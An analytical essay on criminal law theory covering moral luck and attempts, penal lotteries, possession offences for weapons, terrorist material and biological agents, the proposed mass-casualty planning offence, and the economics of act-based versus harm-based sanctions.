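His best example is a father who stabbed his son, pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence. He was out on parole when the son, who had been in hospital ever since, died of his injuries. Prosecutors then charged the father with murder, though nothing he had done in the meantime made him more dangerous or more wicked. Similarly, a man named Malone killed his friend in a game of Russian roulette and was convicted of second-degree murder. He would have been just as dangerous if the bullet had been in another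 chamber, but he might then have committed no crime at all.

Kadish's argument is strongest on who is dangerous, and he is less sure whether the law should change. He concedes that governments sometimes have to defer to the public's irrational beliefs to keep its support. If people would lose faith in courts that treated a death as irrelevant, that might be a reason to keep the rule. Whether a lighter sentence for a failed attempt affects would-be criminals' decisions is a separate question.

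According to Bittner's *Punishment for Criminal Attempts* (2008), the English scholar Andrew Ashworth makes a narrower proposal, confining equal punishment to *complete* attempts, in which the person has done everything they planned to do. A gunman who fires and misses has made a complete attempt, but one arrested while taking aim has not, because he might still have lowered the gun. This avoids punishing people for a final decision they never made. But courts must then decide when an attempt is complete, which is easy for a shooting but harder for a burglary or a sexual assault.

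Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), would go further and remove results from the criminal law. They argue that people are blameworthy for the risks they believe they are imposing on others and for their reasons for imposing them. According to Lamond's *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, they rely mainly on the arguments that nobody has shown why outcomes should matter and that rules about causing results lead to insoluble problems, and less on the idea that people lack control over outcomes. Burrage's case supports them to some extent. If only the sale counted, no court would have needed to ask whether Banka might have survived without the heroin. But their scheme makes liability depend on what a person believed about the risk, which is often harder to prove than a death, and it leaves out people who never noticed the risk.

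### Why results might count after all

The most common reply to the argument against luck is that it would leave nobody responsible for anything. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, points out that nobody has *complete* control over anything. A gunman does not control the wind, but he controls whether he fires, and the victim would not have died if he had not fired. Lamond agrees that this is enough control to make the gunman responsible for the death.

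Luck also affects much more than the result. In *Why the Successful Assassin is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, Katz (2000) points out that a would-be assassin would have avoided conviction if he had had a gentler upbringing, never met his enemy, or had a sneezing fit just as he was deciding whether to kill. Few people think this kind of luck makes convictions unfair, so Katz asks why luck should become intolerable only after the assassin pulls the trigger.

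Alexander and Ferzan answer that a choice is different in kind from everything before and after it. Upbringing and opportunity affect which choices a person faces, but the person still makes the choice, and nothing that happens later can make it better or worse. This is a good answer because it shows that a person can consistently accept luck in circumstances but reject luck in outcomes, though it does not prove that they must.

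Katz also appeals to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experience they want. Most people would rather really write a novel than float in a tank believing they had written one, so they care about what actually happens as well as how it feels. Katz argues that the same should apply to bad deeds, so a person should feel guiltier about a real murder than a simulated one. The analogy is imperfect because someone who kills inside a simulation may know beforehand that nobody can get hurt, whereas the assassin who misses expected a real death.

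The British philosopher Antony Duff argues that what a person has done includes its effect on the world. Abdul Aziz develops this idea by comparing how people react to "X killed Y" and "X tried to kill Y". They feel shock and grief at the first and relief at the second, so a court that gave the same sentence in both cases would ignore something that matters to everyone involved. In *Harm Matters*, Lippke also favours lighter sentences for failed attempts but is unconvinced by this argument. People may simply be prone to blame someone more when things turn out badly, and a common reaction can still be irrational. People are also relieved mainly for the victim, and it is not obvious why the attacker should benefit.

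Lippke's own view (2017) is that sentences should impose a loss on offenders in proportion to the harm they did to their victims, with a discount if they acted recklessly or negligently. A failed attempter has done no such harm, so on this view the only reasons to punish them are to deter attempts and to keep dangerous people off the streets. That seems to leave little reason to severely punish a failed murderer who is no longer a threat and whose punishment would deter nobody, yet most people would think that they deserve a long sentence.

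Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher influenced by Kant, thinks the debate starts in the wrong place. People who object to luck begin with a private decision and ask what the result adds to it. In *Closing the Gap* (2008), Ripstein begins with the completed wrong, in which one person interferes with another's freedom, and treats a failed attempt as falling short of it. He thinks courts do not exist to measure how wicked people are, so he sees no puzzle if two equally wicked people receive different sentences. His account explains why murder and attempted murder are different crimes, but it is less helpful on how much their sentences should differ. It is also hard to reconcile with the large part intention plays in grading homicide, where judges do seem to be assessing the offender's state of mind.

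Lamond discusses Andrew Simester's compromise view that a successful killer is to blame for more than a failed one, but does not deserve more blame. On this view, murder and attempted murder should have different names, because only one involves a death, but the offenders deserve the same punishment. Tiffany (2023) rejects this compromise in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*. Tiffany treats deserved blame as the wrongfulness of an act multiplied by the person's responsibility for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two gunmen can both score 1 for responsibility and still deserve different amounts of blame if killing is a worse wrong than trying to kill. This mostly moves the disagreement to whether luck can make an act more wrongful.

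Sarch's solution avoids that question. He assumes that Jack and Jill are equally culpable and deserve the same punishment. He then argues that legislatures have a duty not to be cruel, which they would breach if they always punished people as much as they deserved. Punishing people who did no harm somewhat less than they deserve is a suitable way to fulfil that duty. The weakness is that a legislature could also fulfil it by shortening everyone's sentence, as Sarch accepts, but he needs to show only that the difference is permissible. Of all these arguments, his relies on the fewest controversial assumptions. It also suggests that mercy towards Jack is a reason to punish him less than he deserves, but not a reason to punish Jill more than she deserves.

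### David Lewis's penal lottery

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), suggested that the two gunmen may already be receiving the same punishment. Suppose a court made everyone who shot at another person draw straws, and gave a long sentence to those who drew a short straw and a lighter sentence to the rest. The prisoners would serve different terms, but each would have faced the same risk, so in a sense the court would have treated them equally.

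The court could set the odds of the long sentence by how dangerous the shot was, so that a shot with a 50% chance of killing carried a 50% chance of the long sentence. It could even decide the sentence by restaging the shooting with a dummy to see whether the bullet hit. But the original shooting already had exactly the right odds. The present system therefore works like a lottery in which the shooter gets the long sentence if the victim dies.

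Suppose the sentence is 20 years if the victim dies and 8 years if not. For a gunman whose shot has a 50% chance of killing, the average sentence is:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 years

Out of 100 such gunmen, about 50 would serve 20 years and 50 would serve 8. A flat sentence of 14 years would add up to the same total. For a gunman whose shot has only a 10% chance of killing, the average is:

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 years

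The lottery makes the treatment of drivers look less strange. If an act of dangerous driving has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and the sentence for a death is 6 years, the average punishment for taking that risk is about five hours in prison. Few people would think that excessive. The problem is that the punishment falls entirely on about one driver in 10,000, who serves all six years.

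Courts do not accept this kind of gamble when it is open. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a pickpocket would spend 20 or 30 days in jail, which helped end his career as a judge. A lottery also favours incompetent killers. The gunman with a 10% chance may have wanted his victim dead as much as the better shot did, but his average sentence is much lighter. Lewis did not claim to know whether a penal lottery was just. He argued that if the present system is unjust, the reason cannot simply be that equally guilty people receive unequal sentences.

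### How people judge outcomes

Several arguments for weighing results rely on the common feeling that a wrongdoer who succeeds is worse than one who fails. Katz cites surveys by Paul Robinson and John Darley in which people blamed successful offenders more than failed ones. He also repeats Moore's warning that such answers may be contaminated, because most people already know that courts punish attempts less.

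In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave people short stories that varied what a character wanted, what the character believed and whether harm followed. Participants judged whether an act was wrong mainly by the character's state of mind. When they judged how much blame or punishment the character deserved, they also considered whether the character had caused harm.

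One of Cushman's findings is a reason to doubt these reactions. In one story, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing the rival is allergic to them. People punished the runner less if the rival died from hazelnuts already in the salad than if he survived. The runner did the same thing with the same intention in both versions, and it is hard to see why an unrelated death should count in the runner's favour. Cushman suggests that people start with the harm and look for whoever caused it, and that once they find another cause, they partly lose interest in the person who tried to do harm.

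Outcomes also affect how people punish and reward others when real money is at stake. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*. One player divided $10 between herself and another player by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could produce any of the three splits. The second player knew which die she had chosen, and so what she had probably intended, and could then add to or subtract from her earnings. Both the choice of die and the result of the roll, which she could not control, influenced these decisions.

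People's judgements of blame and punishment seem to change when they can compare the lucky and unlucky cases side by side. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed the same participants both versions of a story, and the great majority judged the two people equally blameworthy. Outcome affected how much punishment they chose more than it affected blame. When different groups each saw only one version, outcome affected all their judgements.

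The same may be true when an offender regrets the crime. In 1979 an Indiana man named Smith stabbed his uncle twice in the chest during a drunken quarrel, chased him down the street, then burst into tears and drove him to hospital at high speed. The uncle survived, so Smith could ask for credit for saving him. If the uncle had died on the way, most American states would have given Smith no such defence. The 479 participants in survey experiments saw no meaningful difference between successful and unsuccessful rescues. Jurors never compare the two outcomes because they hear only about the one that happened.

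Knowing that harm happened can also distort judgments of carelessness, because people who know about an accident tend to think that it was always likely. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of participants deciding in advance thought the city should pay. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to. Telling participants to guard against hindsight did not help.

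Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń confirmed the pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023). When the outcome was harmful, participants thought the harm had been more probable, and therefore that the person had been more negligent and culpable. Some ways of reducing the effect looked promising, but others failed.

This matters a great deal for deaths on the road. Jurors in Jill's trial would know that a child had died, which may make her driving seem more dangerous to them than it would have seemed to a police officer who saw it harm no one. The death would then count against her twice, once in the verdict and again by raising the maximum sentence from two years to life. The experiments used invented stories and small sums of money, so they cannot show how large the effect is in a real trial, where jurors hear much more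 evidence and discuss it together.

### Why planned drug sales rank with completed ones

In England, possession with intent to supply has the same maximum sentence and sentencing guideline as actual supply, whereas attempted murder is treated as less serious than murder. This difference arises partly because the two comparisons involve different stages of a crime.

| Stage | Drugs | Killing |
|---|---|---|
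| Getting ready | Possession with intent to supply | Often too early for attempted murder |
| Doing the act | Supply | Attempted murder |
| Someone dies | 20-year minimum in US federal law, sometimes manslaughter in England | Murder |

A sale creates a risk of the harms that drug laws exist to prevent, such as addiction or overdose, much as firing a gun creates a risk of death. Murder should therefore be compared with a supply that kills, which American law punishes far more than an ordinary sale. English law sometimes does too. Drug law and homicide law both give weight to the final harm, so this part of the oddity mostly disappears.

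Drug law still ranks the first stage with the second, and the argument about luck helps only a little here. In the Soho cases, Leveson reasoned that who turned up to buy was a matter of chance, which is close to what Feinberg and Kadish say about bullets. This works for a dealer who has handed a wrap to an undercover officer, because he has done everything he meant to do. It works less well for someone whose drugs are still in his pocket. He has not done the last act, so Ashworth's case for equal punishment does not cover him. Kadish does defend punishing people who still have more to do, but partly because the law of attempts requires them to have come close to success. Possession with intent has no such requirement.

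People who think results should count have even less reason to treat possession with intent to supply like actual supply, because nobody has yet received anything harmful. Ranking the two equally has to rest on the practical case for letting police step in before a sale. That case is strong for a street dealer but weak for someone like Christopher Broomes, who planned to share cocaine with his friends. Both sides of the debate about luck would give him at least some credit because police stopped him before he shared it.

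## When is it fair to punish possession of something dangerous?

Legislatures punish possession of guns, knives, bomb-making instructions and dangerous germs as well as drugs, and they do not always require proof that the holder meant any harm. Punishment is easiest to defend when the holder planned to hurt someone or left a dangerous thing where others could get at it. It is hardest to defend when someone with no such plan, who may not even have known what the object was, faces years in prison. A ban may still be sensible in that case, but that does not mean everyone who breaks it deserves a long sentence.

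### Four kinds of offence

Possession offences differ mainly in the part that the holder's purpose plays at trial.

| Kind | Example | What prosecutors must prove | What the holder can argue | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Handgun (Firearms Act 1968, section 5) | He had it, and it is a prohibited weapon | Nothing about his purpose | 10 years, and normally at least 5 |
| Good reason | Knife in public (Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 139) | He had it in a public place | He had a good reason, which he must prove | 4 years |
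| Good reason | Information useful to a terrorist (Terrorism Act 2000, section 58) | He had it and knew what kind of information it was | He had a reasonable excuse, which prosecutors must then disprove | 15 years |
| Further intent | Gun (Firearms Act 1968, section 16) | He had it and meant to endanger life | He had no such plan | Life |
| Approved purposes | Biological agents (U.S. Code, Title 18, section 175(b)) | He had a type or amount that no peaceful purpose justifies | His purpose was peaceful | 10 years |

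### Guns and the outright ban

Britain banned almost all private handguns in 1997, the year after a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. An adult caught with one normally gets at least five years in prison, even after pleading guilty, unless the judge finds exceptional circumstances. The person's reasons for having the gun can affect the sentence but not whether they are guilty.

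Prosecutors also do not have to show that someone caught with a banned firearm knew it was a weapon. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who said they had mistaken a stun gun shaped like a torch for a real torch. In 2009 Paul Clarke, a former soldier, took a sawn-off shotgun to a police station in Surrey and said he had found it in his garden. A jury convicted him of possessing it, a serious firearms offence, though the judge found exceptional circumstances and suspended the sentence. Drug law gives a defence to a mother who confiscates her son's heroin and hands it in, but gun law has no similar defence.

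Defenders of the ban can point out that it is clear and that almost anyone can obey it. Police do not have to wait for evidence of a plan, and a gang member cannot escape by claiming to be a collector. But the ban is hard on the few people who break it innocently. In a 2005 case about a man who had bought a replica gun online, the Court of Appeal observed that a deterrent sentence cannot deter someone who has no idea that he is doing wrong.

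### Knives, manuals and good reasons

A chef can lawfully carry his knives to work, a Sikh can carry a kirpan for religious reasons, and anyone can carry a small folding pocketknife without giving a reason. A person who carries a kitchen knife because he feels safer with it usually has no defence, since a general fear of crime is not normally a good reason.

Someone accused of carrying a knife has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he had a good reason. In *Lambert*, the House of Lords refused to interpret drug law as placing this burden on the accused, but the High Court accepted it for knives in 2001. The holder knows why he has the knife, and a chef, for example, can easily prove his occupation. But Parliament has since doubled the maximum sentence from two years to four, so the argument for making him prove his innocence is weaker than it was.

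Section 58 of the Terrorism Act covers information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The information must by its nature call for an explanation, so a bomb recipe counts but a train timetable does not. Prosecutors do not have to show that the holder sympathises with terrorists. A journalist or an academic researcher may have a reasonable excuse, and once there is some evidence of one, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

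An excuse for possession has to be one that an ordinary person would find reasonable, which can be hard on people who are ill or foolish. In *R v G* (2009), a prisoner with schizophrenia had collected information about explosives, apparently to annoy the prison staff. The House of Lords held that his illness did not make this a reasonable excuse, though it might reduce his sentence.

Most people who break this law probably never plan an attack. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet*, most terrorist offences by young people in recent years have involved online activity, such as having or sharing terrorist material, and officials consider some of these young people a low terrorism risk. A bomb manual on a boy's phone is a good reason for police to investigate him, but a weaker reason to convict him of terrorism.

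### Proving that someone meant to kill

When someone is charged with having a gun or explosives with intent to endanger life, the argument at trial is about what the defendant planned to do. Hall (2025), the barrister who reviews British terrorism law for the government, describes two examples in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*.

Kyle Davies, aged 19, ordered a pistol and ammunition on the dark web. Officers in the United States intercepted the package and alerted the British police. Davies said he wanted the gun to kill himself and had only a "vague idea" of anything else. But he had listed petrol, a gas mask and body armour, drawn up a budget of more than £10,000, and sketched 77 stick men to represent the victims of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik. A jury convicted him in 2019.

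Damon Smith left a home-made bomb on a London Underground train in 2016 and claimed it was a prank. The bomb contained ball bearings, which would have been useless for a prank and deadly in an explosion, and the jury rejected his story.

Both cases had unusually good evidence, and in Smith's the holder had gone far beyond possession. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 gives prosecutors an easier route. It applies to someone who has an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose, but he has a defence if that was not his purpose. Once he raises the defence, prosecutors have to disprove it, so they end up having to prove a purpose anyway, as Hall notes. The wording mainly makes an unexplained article enough to start a case.

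### Germs and approved purposes

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Having them was not a federal crime unless prosecutors could show that he meant them as a weapon. He pleaded guilty to fraud for lying to the supplier about his laboratory and received probation.

In 2001, Congress made it a crime under section 175(b) to knowingly possess a biological agent or toxin if its type or quantity is not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". Prosecutors must prove that there is no such justification, but they need not prove a plan to hurt anyone. A separate section, 175b, bars certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from having the most dangerous agents, and anyone else who has them must register.

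Maximum penalties depend on the holder's state of mind. Possessing a listed agent without registering carries up to 5 years in prison, possessing an agent without a peaceful justification carries up to 10, and possessing one for use as a weapon carries up to life. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 has a similar test of peaceful purpose but a single maximum of life, so the judge alone decides how much less severe cases should be punished.

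A law against possessing something dangerous allows a conviction without proof that the person intended harm. In 2008, Roger Bergendorff fell gravely ill in a Las Vegas motel room after exposure to ricin, a poison made from castor beans. He denied meaning to use it on anyone, but prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended to, and he received three and a half years in prison.

The drawback is that the authorities first decide whether a purpose looks peaceful. In 2004 emergency workers came to the home of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, because his wife had died of heart failure. They noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria that he used in his art, and federal agents searched the house for evidence of bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless, and prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, not under the biological weapons law. A judge did not dismiss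 the case until 2008.

### What intent adds to a knife

Parliament has recently added an intent offence to the knife laws, so the same object can now carry several different penalties.

| Where the kitchen knife is | What the holder plans | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| In a drawer at home | To cook | No offence |
| In a jacket in the street | Nothing in particular | 4 years |
| In a drawer at home | To stab a neighbour | 7 years, once the new offence is in force |
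| In a jacket in the street | To stab a neighbour | 7 years, once the new offence is in force |

Section 28 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new offence of having a blade or other offensive weapon, in public or in private, with intent to use it for unlawful violence, to make someone fear such violence, to cause serious damage to property, or to help somebody else do any of these. Even a hammer can count as a weapon if the holder means to hurt someone with it. Repeat offenders face a minimum sentence.

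Section 28 is probably not yet in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 28 still had no start date in late July. Under section 255, ministers set the start date for most provisions by regulations.

The government's original proposal set a maximum sentence of four years, the same as for carrying a knife without a good reason. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explained that the offence was for people who arm themselves for violence but whom police stop before they can attack. If the maximum had stayed at four years, proving a plan for violence would not have raised the maximum sentence for someone caught in the street. It would have mattered only for knives kept at home, which are mostly legal.

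Possessing a knife with violent intent carries up to seven years in prison, three more than carrying one in public without that intent. In private, possession without intent carries no sentence at all. Punishing intent this way seems right in principle, because a man on his way to stab somebody has done something much worse than a man who carries the same knife in the same street out of bravado. Section 28 might also catch a man like Gary Geddes, who had a knife but had not gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt.

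The offence covers very different plans. Hall thought a four-year maximum too low for someone contemplating a killing, and seven years may also be too low. But seven years looks high for someone who only meant to frighten an ex-boyfriend. Before the Act, a person who threatened someone with a knife in public faced a maximum of four years, so planning a threat will carry a higher maximum than making one did. Judges can avoid the worst results by giving people who planned only a threat sentences well below the maximum.

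### The case against punishing risk

Andrew Ashworth would punish attempts as severely as completed crimes only when the offender has taken every step they planned. He thinks many possession offences based only on risk are unfair, for three main reasons. Possession is a weak basis for guilt, since it need not involve doing anything beyond keeping an object, and some of the offences require very little fault. The feared harm may never happen, because it depends on later decisions by the holder or someone else. Sentences also tend to reflect how serious that harm would be, so they can be out of proportion to what the person has done.

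The sentence for possessing a handgun supports his argument. A man who keeps an illegal pistol in his wardrobe normally gets at least five years, which is the maximum for recklessly fracturing someone's skull under section 20 of the Offences Against the Person Act. It is hard to see how the pistol's owner could be more to blame than the man who caused the injury.

Ashworth makes two exceptions. He accepts offences that require a further intent, because the holder has already decided to do harm. He also accepts offences of failing to keep a dangerous object safe. A farmer who leaves a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table with children in the house is responsible for the danger and has already done wrong, whether or not he ever means to fire it.

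In *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility*, Ashworth (2017) connects this to a broader trend. Attempt and conspiracy already let the police step in before harm occurs, and newer terrorism offences apply earlier still. The offence of preparing for terrorism at least requires an intention to commit terrorism. Ashworth objects that many possession offences, and offences of belonging to a banned group, require no such intention, though he does not oppose early intervention as such. He wants the state to prevent harm by means that respect the ordinary principles of responsibility.

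Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch point out that murder is itself the harm the law exists to prevent, whereas having a gun is a crime only because somebody may later decide to use it. They argue that the state therefore needs a reason to hold the owner responsible now for a decision that nobody has yet made. An intention to shoot someone is a good reason, but if he has no such intention, the state is punishing a competent adult on the assumption that he will choose badly.

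Few people who carry a knife will ever kill with it. In the year to September 2024, police in England and Wales recorded 27,945 offences of possessing a blade or point and 550 homicides. Knives were used in about 44% of the homicides, or roughly 240, so there were more than 100 recorded possession offences for each fatal stabbing. The true number of carriers per death must be higher, because police catch only some carriers. But many more carriers injure, rob or threaten people than kill, and carrying may spread if others arm themselves in response, so the risk is not negligible.

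Douglas Husak, an American legal philosopher, accepts that the state may sometimes punish people for creating risks, but only on certain conditions:

- the risk must be substantial;
- the ban must actually reduce it;
- the harm in question must be one that the state could punish people for causing deliberately; and
- the person must be to blame in relation to that harm, and not just for breaking a rule.

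The handgun ban easily meets the third condition and may well meet the first two. It fails the last one for the collector who keeps a pistol locked away and for the men who thought they had a torch. Section 58 has trouble with the first condition as well, because one more copy of a manual already online adds little danger. Husak's second condition usefully adds to Ashworth's argument, because even a blameworthy risk-taker has a complaint if punishing him protects nobody.

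Markus Dubber, another critic, is more concerned with how the police use these offences. He compares them to the old vagrancy laws, which let officers arrest anyone they thought undesirable. Possession is easy to find in a search and easy to prove in court, so prosecutors can use it against people they suspect of something else. By his figures, about a fifth of prison sentences in New York in 1998 were for possession, mostly of drugs. His objection applies most strongly to outright bans, where prosecutors have the least to prove. But it is partly about how the police choose whom to search, which a fairly written offence would not change.

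*Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* (2013), a book chapter, contains a more political version of the worry. It treats such offences as the result of taking the liberal aim of harm prevention too far. On this view, citizens can control a government only if they are independent of it, and a government that punishes them in advance for what they might do undermines that independence. The argument seems overstated for a ban on handguns, which doesn't affect people's political lives, but more plausible for offences of possessing information.

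### When the risk itself is enough

Almost all dangerous objects have some innocent use. Before 1997, tens of thousands of people in Britain legally owned handguns, many of them for target shooting, and laboratories need plague bacteria to develop treatments. Supporters of a ban who say an object has no innocent use usually mean that its innocent uses are not worth the danger. That can justify banning and confiscating the object, but it does little to show how much punishment the person who had it deserves.

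It can be fair to punish possession when the possible harm is too large to wait for. Suppose that one knife carrier in 10,000 will kill one person, and that one person in 10,000 who grows plague bacteria at home will cause 10,000 deaths. On average, that is one death per 10,000 knife carriers and one death per plague grower. A government would be reckless to let people grow plague until it could prove what they were planning.

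The scale of the danger also weakens the argument about later choices. Someone with ricin or a live pathogen can kill by accident, as Bergendorff nearly killed himself, without ever deciding to attack. A pistol in a locked cabinet is much less dangerous if nobody decides to use it. If someone knows he has such a substance, and no peaceful purpose justifies it, he is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with other people's lives. That is close to Ashworth's exception for people who fail to keep dangerous things safe, and it makes a prison sentence fair without proof of a plan.

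The remaining reply is that intent may be impossible to prove in time. Harris's case illustrates this, since by the time his purpose became clear it might have been too late. This is much less true of guns and knives. Prosecutors proved intent against Davies before he had hurt anyone, and section 28 rests on the assumption that they can do the same with knives. It is also dangerous to accept difficulty of proof too readily as an argument, because it would apply to almost any crime and is the convenience that Dubber complains of.

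Police can also deal with a dangerous object without punishing its owner. The Bill that became the 2026 Act included a power for officers lawfully on private property to seize a knife if they reasonably suspect that someone will use it for violence. The owner can ask a magistrates' court to return it. In the 2023 consultation, some people worried about how officers would use this power, but losing a knife to a mistaken seizure is less serious than a mistaken conviction, which can mean years in prison.

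Licensing is another option. The British government is consulting on a proposal to ban the sale, manufacture and import of crossbows and to require existing owners to get a licence and pass police checks, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Moves to Ban Crossbow Sales and Force Owners Through Police Checks* (2026). A licence lets the state ask about purpose in advance rather than at a trial, but the checks have to work. Police in Devon took away Jake Davison's shotgun and certificate after he assaulted two teenagers in 2020, then returned them in July 2021. A few weeks later he shot five people dead in Plymouth.

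### Planning a mass killing

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport and tried to murder others. Prosecutors found no evidence that he wanted to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the attack was not legally terrorism. The government asked Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the law had a gap.

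Hall found a gap in the law for people who plan alone. If two people agree to carry out a massacre, they are guilty of conspiracy to murder. In 2018 a jury convicted two teenagers from Northallerton who had planned a school shooting when they were 14. A lone planner commits no equivalent offence until he goes far enough to be guilty of an attempt. If police raided his house and found a careful handwritten plan for a massacre, they could not prosecute him for the plan. If they also found a crossbow and material idolising the Columbine killers, they might be able to arrest him on suspicion of terrorism, but they still could not prosecute him for planning the attack.

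Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism and does anything to prepare for it is guilty of an offence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Researching a target can be enough. The law has sent dozens of suspects to prison, according to BBC News' *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*.

Hall recommended a similar offence without the ideological element. It would apply to anyone who intended to kill two or more people and did anything to prepare, and the maximum sentence would also be life imprisonment. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, took up the idea. The offence would cover people such as Nicholas Prosper, who killed his mother and two siblings in 2024 and had been planning a mass shooting at a school.

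The offence of planning a mass casualty attack is still a proposal. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which set out the government's programme in May, announced a National Security Bill in response to Southport, with measures to protect people from extreme violence. In its July response to the Southport Inquiry, the UK government was still promising to legislate against planning such an attack.

On Ashworth's principles, Hall's offence is fairer than the handgun ban because it would require an intention to kill. It would also remove an inconsistency in current law, under which someone planning a massacre for a cause can get life in prison, but someone planning the same massacre for fame may have committed no crime.

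The words "any conduct" are dangerous because they could cover acts that are innocent in themselves, such as buying a rucksack or looking up a school's address. The case would then depend almost entirely on what a jury made of the person's writings and searches. Hall warns that such offences rely on police, prosecutors and juries not making "terrible mistakes" about what someone intended. He also points out that many young people watch violent material and boast about violence online, but only a tiny fraction ever act. In the year to March 2024, Prevent, the government's scheme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, received 162 referrals about possible school massacres and took on 19 of them.

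Terrorism law has a partial safeguard, because prosecutors must prove an ideological purpose as well as a violent one. Hall's offence would drop that and require an intent to kill at least two people instead, which is a poor substitute because fantasists often imagine many victims. Requiring some practical step, such as getting a weapon or visiting the target, would protect more fantasists, but it would also let some real planners go free for longer, which is presumably why Hall did not include it.

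A person might also change his mind. Under Hall's wording, a teenager who wrote a plan in earnest and burned it a week later would already have committed an offence with a maximum sentence of life. Germany does not punish people for an attempt they voluntarily abandon. The case for a similar rule is stronger at the planning stage, when nobody has yet been in danger, and the rule would give planners a reason to stop.

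The new offence probably would not have stopped Rudakubana. Police found him with a knife on a bus in 2022 and took him home. Before the attack he had also made ricin and had an al-Qaeda manual, both already crimes. If officers had searched his house, they could have arrested him without proving what he was planning. They did not search it, and another offence would help only if it gave them a reason to.

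## When is it more effective to act before harm than to wait for it?

Leaving fairness aside, acting before harm usually works better when the people who create a danger could not pay for the damage, would probably escape punishment, or do not understand the risk. Waiting usually works better when they understand the risk better than the government does and have enough money to pay for the damage. Most serious criminals have little money and a good chance of escaping punishment, which is a practical reason to punish attempts and some kinds of possession.

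### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir to stop people polluting it. It can impose an *act-based sanction*, which penalises an act whether or not harm follows, such as a fine for a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and impose a *harm-based sanction* on whoever caused it, such as an order that a careless driver compensate a pedestrian. Criminal law uses both kinds of sanction. A gunman who misses goes to prison for shooting, and the extra years he would serve if he killed someone are harm-based.

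The Harvard economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that affect whether waiting for harm works in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He extended the analysis to criminal law in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). The examples below come from his *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003).

- **Who knows more about the risk.** Officials may have no idea how many people walk past an exposed electric wire, so a penalty for an actual injury is easier to get right than a penalty for leaving the wire there. But if officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers do not, the threat of paying damages will not change what farmers do.
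- **Whether the wrongdoer could pay.** A cinema fire can kill far more people than the owner could ever compensate.
- **Whether the wrongdoer would face a claim.** It is hard to trace food poisoning to a particular kitchen, or a cancer to a radiation leak decades earlier.
- **What enforcement costs.** Most dangerous acts do no harm, so a system that waits for harm has far fewer cases to deal with. Shavell thinks that penalising every careless act could produce at least a thousand times as many cases as accident law does now. But early action can also be cheap, since a fence around a reservoir costs less than guards.

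### A leak that may never happen

Suppose a small company stores chemicals beside a river. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would cause £10 million of damage. A safety valve costing £5,000 a year would remove the risk. The company has assets of £1 million.

The expected harm, meaning the average over many such companies, is:

£10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = £10,000 a year

The valve costs half as much, so it is worth having. But if the only threat is a claim for damages after a leak, the company cannot lose more than it owns:

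£1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = £1,000 a year

The valve costs £5,000 and would save the company an average of £1,000, so the company doesn't install it. If the leak happens, people downstream bear the other £9 million of damage.

Now suppose inspectors visit one company in five each year and fine any that has no valve. The fine works if a one in five chance of paying it costs the company more than the valve does:

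fine × 1/5 > £5,000, so the fine must exceed £25,000

| What the company faces | Chance of paying | Average cost a year | Does it fit the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages, with £1 million in assets | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 | No |
| Damages, with £10 million in assets | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | Yes |
| A £20,000 fine for having no valve | 1 in 5 | £4,000 | No |
| A £30,000 fine for having no valve | 1 in 5 | £6,000 | Yes |

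For damages alone to work, the company would need more than £5 million, which is 200 times the fine. The main advantage of act-based sanctions is that they apply more often, so they can be much smaller and a small company can afford them. The calculation assumes that the company cares only about average costs, and an owner who fears bankruptcy might fit the valve anyway.

Inspections also cost money. If there were 1,000 such companies, valves for all of them would cost £5 million a year and prevent an average of £10 million of damage. The 200 inspections would cancel out the £5 million gain only if each cost £25,000.

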